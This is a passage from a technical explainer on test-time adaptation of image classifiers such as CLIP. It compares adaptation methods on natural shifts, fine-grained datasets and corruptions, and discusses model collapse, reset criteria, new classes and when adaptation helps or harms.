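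The main tests used a CLIP vision transformer. Without adaptation, it classified 66.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. The table shows its average accuracy on three other groups of datasets. The natural-shift group contains ImageNetV2, sketches, artistic renditions and ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs. The fine-grained group has ten datasets, most of them on specialised subjects such as aircraft models, flowers and satellite images. The corruption group uses the ImageNet-C corruptions at their highest severity.

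| Method | What it changes or uses | Natural shifts | Fine-grained | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | 63.8 | 25.5 |
| TPT | Wording of the class phrases, as learned vectors | 59.9 | 65.0 | 25.6 |
| TPS | Position of each class's phrase vector | 63.0 | 65.2 | 27.4 |
| ZERO | Vote over altered copies | 60.9 | 64.1 | 23.0 |
| ECALP | Stored features of earlier images | 60.2 | 68.0 | 29.8 |
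| OnZeta | Stored estimates of class frequencies and appearance | 59.9 | 69.4 | 29.4 |
| Tent | Normalisation layers | 57.6 | 64.3 | 26.9 |
| SAR | Normalisation layers, skipping uncertain images | 57.5 | 63.9 | 31.6 |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers, with a stricter choice of images | 57.9 | 64.3 | 35.0 |

Normalisation methods perform best under corruption but add less than one point on natural shifts. This fits their assumption, because noise and blur change the statistics of features throughout the network, while an unusual photograph of a known object may not. A transformer's normalisation layers usually compute their statistics from each image separately, so there are no recorded values to re-estimate, and these methods adjust only the layers' scale and shift parameters. DeYO adjusts the same layers as Tent but scores 8 points higher, mainly because it is more selective about which images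 it learns from. Among other checks, it tests how much a prediction changes when patches of the image are rearranged. DeYO still recovers less than a quarter of the accuracy lost to corruption.

The five best methods on the fine-grained datasets all store evidence across inputs. A single photograph shows little about how one aircraft model differs from similar ones, but a method that stores evidence can gradually learn what each class looks like from a stream of photographs. On natural shifts, TPS leads with 63.0%, and DoTA, the best method that stores evidence, reaches 62.5%.

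Some of these leads probably come from better text descriptions of the classes rather than from adaptation. The unadapted model uses a single phrase per class, while OnZeta uses seven and TPS uses descriptions written with GPT-4's help. On ImageNet-A, unadapted CLIP scored 47.9%. TPS scored 52.0% with a learning rate so low that it could hardly adapt, and 58.5% at its normal rate. Richer descriptions may therefore account for about four points of TPS's gain.

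The ranking of methods under corruption also depends on the network. BATCLIP, which tunes normalisation layers, raised the transformer's accuracy on corrupted images from 25.5% to 30.9%. On a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder, it lowered accuracy from 11.3% to 3.2% on corrupted images and from 58.2% to 36.4% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. DeYO and SAR have no reported results on that network, so it is unclear whether all normalisation methods fail there. Tuning normalisation layers can therefore reduce accuracy even when the shift is known to be low-level.

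The choice of which predictions to learn from mattered more than the amount of training. TPT makes 63 altered copies of each image and learns from the tenth of the 64 views on which its predictions are most confident. Raising the number of training steps per image from 1 to 20 improved its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 52.0% to 56.1%, but took 15 times as long. Learning from all the views lowered its accuracy to 49.1%, and the same change lowered the accuracy of TPS by almost eight points.

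In another test, images of the same class tended to arrive together in runs. Most of the methods stayed close to unadapted CLIP and did worse as the runs became longer. Two methods designed for such streams, StatA and MOON, improved instead, reaching 53.5% and 71.0% when each class arrived in one unbroken block. They predict a batch of images jointly, so they can use the fact that neighbouring images probably share a class. That information is available only if the deployed stream has such runs.

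An earlier benchmark gives more reason to doubt that newer methods are generally better. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that later methods that treat each image separately gained little over the 2022 method TPT. It also tested seven such methods on SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP but with a different training objective. Unadapted SigLIP averaged 73.9% on the fine-grained datasets, and only TPT did better, at 74.1%, though some methods added four or five points on the natural shifts. Gains in accuracy often came with worse results on other measures, including calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

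### Several shifts in one stream

Research on adaptation often tests one corruption at a time, with the classes in random order. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) calls this the "mild" setting. In "wild" settings, class frequencies change over time, inputs arrive one at a time, or several shifts occur together.

Mixed shifts are a problem because the same correction is applied to every input. Suppose half the photographs in a batch have the haze from the earlier example and half are clear. Without adaptation, the error is 42% on the hazy photographs and 2.3% on the clear ones. Re-estimating the statistics on the whole batch lowers the error on the hazy photographs to 15.4% but raises it to 5.4% on the clear ones. The average error falls from 22% to 10%, which hides the harm to the clear photographs. Re-estimating the statistics separately for each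 group would give an error of 2.3% on both.

In *MoETTA*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured this conflict in a vision transformer. They used Tent to adapt the model separately to each of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, then compared the directions in which its weights moved. The average cosine similarity between directions was 0.69, but one corruption's direction had a similarity close to 0 with some of the others. A strong earlier method scored 71.3% on single corruptions and 65.9% on a mixture.

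Their own method gives each normalisation layer several sets of scales and shifts, and a small router chooses one set for each image. On a mixture of all 15 corruptions, it scored 67.2%, compared with 55.5% without adaptation and 63.2% with Tent. Tent still helped considerably, even though its updates were a compromise. The new method depends heavily on a term in the loss that spreads images across the sets, and accuracy fell to 26.3% without it. The method also worked best when the early layers stayed fixed, which is the opposite of what the argument for local repair implies for corruption.

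Other recent methods are designed to use less information from the batch. *MixTTA* (2026) reports gains with mixed corruptions and with only one image at a time, when there are no reliable batch statistics.

### Collapse during long use

A model can minimize Tent's objective by answering "gull" with complete certainty for every photograph, because its entropy is then 0, the lowest possible value. Small updates to a few weights make this solution harder to reach, but a deployed model may process millions of inputs, and each mistaken update makes the next mistake more likely. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, call this model collapse, in which a model predicts only a few classes whatever the input.

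TPT normally discards its changes after each image. When TTABC let them accumulate over ImageNet-A, accuracy fell from 50.6% on the first 500 images to 17.4% on the third 500 and about 3% by the end. TTABC then repeated the test, using true labels to select only altered copies that the model had classified correctly, and accuracy stayed near 60% or above throughout. It remained stable when a fifth of these copies were replaced with misclassified ones, but with half replaced it fell below 3% almost at once. Accumulating updates is therefore harmless in itself, at least over a stream of this length. The collapse came from learning from too many wrong predictions, and a team without labels can't directly check how many there are.

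Adaptation does not always lead to collapse. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) ran Tent on 256 consecutive batches of severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images, cycling through six corruptions without resetting the model. Accuracy on Gaussian noise was 74.4% the first time and 76.4% when the noise returned 160 batches later. This is weak evidence about months of use, because the stream was short, there were only ten classes, and the model was right most of the time once its statistics had been re-estimated.

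The simplest safeguard is to return to the original weights at fixed intervals, such as every 1,000 steps. This discards useful changes along with harmful ones, and the interval may be too long to prevent a collapse. Lim and his colleagues instead reset when predictions become unusually concentrated. They average the class scores over a batch, convert the average to probabilities p̂ₖ, and compute

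C = Σₖ p̂ₖ · ln p̂ₖ

C is lowest when the average prediction is spread evenly over the classes and rises towards 0 as predictions concentrate on one class. When C exceeds its running average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, resetting more layers when the excess is larger. In a test on a long stream of gradually changing corruptions, C was closely related to accuracy (correlation 0.88).

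Predictions also concentrate when many photographs in a row really are of gulls, so the method may reset a model that is working well. It may also never reset a model that confuses classes evenly, as the bird classifier does when backgrounds change.

### New classes and redefined labels

Adaptation methods that make predictions more confident also make new classes harder to detect. Suppose the model with the single feature z receives a photograph of a drone at z = 0.3. It gives "waterbird" a probability of 77%, so a detector that flags anything below 80% would flag the drone. If Tent doubles the feature's scale, the probability rises to 92% and the detector no longer flags it.

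New classes can also make the model less accurate on the old ones. Suppose drones at z = 6 make up a fifth of a batch, and the rest is split evenly between waterbirds and land birds. The drones raise the batch mean from 0 to 1.2. Re-estimation subtracts 1.2 from every value, so the model now recognises a waterbird only if its original z is above 1.2. The error on birds rises from 2.3% to 10.6%, although the birds have not changed.

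Filtering out unfamiliar inputs before adapting would reduce both problems. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) mentions AUTO, which updates the model on unknown inputs and belongs to a group of methods that raise entropy instead of lowering it. Such methods depend on recognising which inputs are unknown, and detectors are worst at this when a new class resembles an old one. Even a perfect filter would not enable the model to predict the missing class.

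No method that adapts only from unlabelled data can respond to a redefined label. In the moderation example, the unlabelled posts are the same whether or not the policy has changed, so the adapted model is the same too. If Tent has any effect on the newly banned posts, it will probably make the model more confident that they are allowed.

### When to leave the model alone

Guha Majumdar and Saha tested how often adaptation makes a model worse, using all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average, and re-estimation alone by 12.2. With the strongest impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white, Tent raised accuracy from 27.1% to 67.0%. But Tent lowered accuracy in six of the 75 conditions, and re-estimation did in seven. These were all mild changes, such as slight fog or extra brightness, on which the original model was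 already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small, and the largest they mention is 1.1 points.

They also tested EATA, a successor to Tent that skips uncertain images and those whose predictions resemble earlier ones. Its results differed from those of plain re-estimation by only 0.09 points on average, probably because it was set to skip any image whose predicted probabilities had a cosine similarity above 0.05 with a running average of earlier predictions. If that average is spread evenly over ten classes, even a completely confident prediction has a similarity of 0.32, so EATA would skip nearly every image. A team that looked only at the improvement over the original model would miss that a method was adding almost nothing to re-estimation.

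These results support adapting when a corruption is severe and the classes arrive in a steady mix, and leaving the model unchanged when it is still accurate. Without labels, though, a team may not know which case applies. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes AETTA, which estimates accuracy from how much predictions disagree when parts of the network are randomly switched off. Estimates like this can help with noise, but they can't detect a new labelling rule, and they may make a model look reliable when it confidently relies on the wrong background.

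A small labelled sample is a better test. The original and adapted models differ in accuracy only on inputs where their predictions differ, so a team can run both on a random sample and label just the disagreements. Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of inputs. A sample of 200 then gives the difference in accuracy with a standard error of about 3 points, which is precise enough to confirm a 12-point gain but not to detect a 1-point loss. If exactly one model is right on 5% of inputs, detecting a 1-point loss takes a sample of about 2,000.

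When backgrounds change or labels are redefined, a team needs new labels both to test the model and to repair it. When inputs have lost too much information, neither adaptation nor more labels will recover it, but the model can abstain. In the earlier noise example, the lowest possible error was 15.9%. If the model passes every photograph with z between −1 and 1 to a person, it abstains on 24% of the photographs, and its error on the rest falls to 8.8%. Tent would raise the model's confidence in the same predictions, so a team whose model abstains below a fixed confidence should choose the threshold again after adapting.
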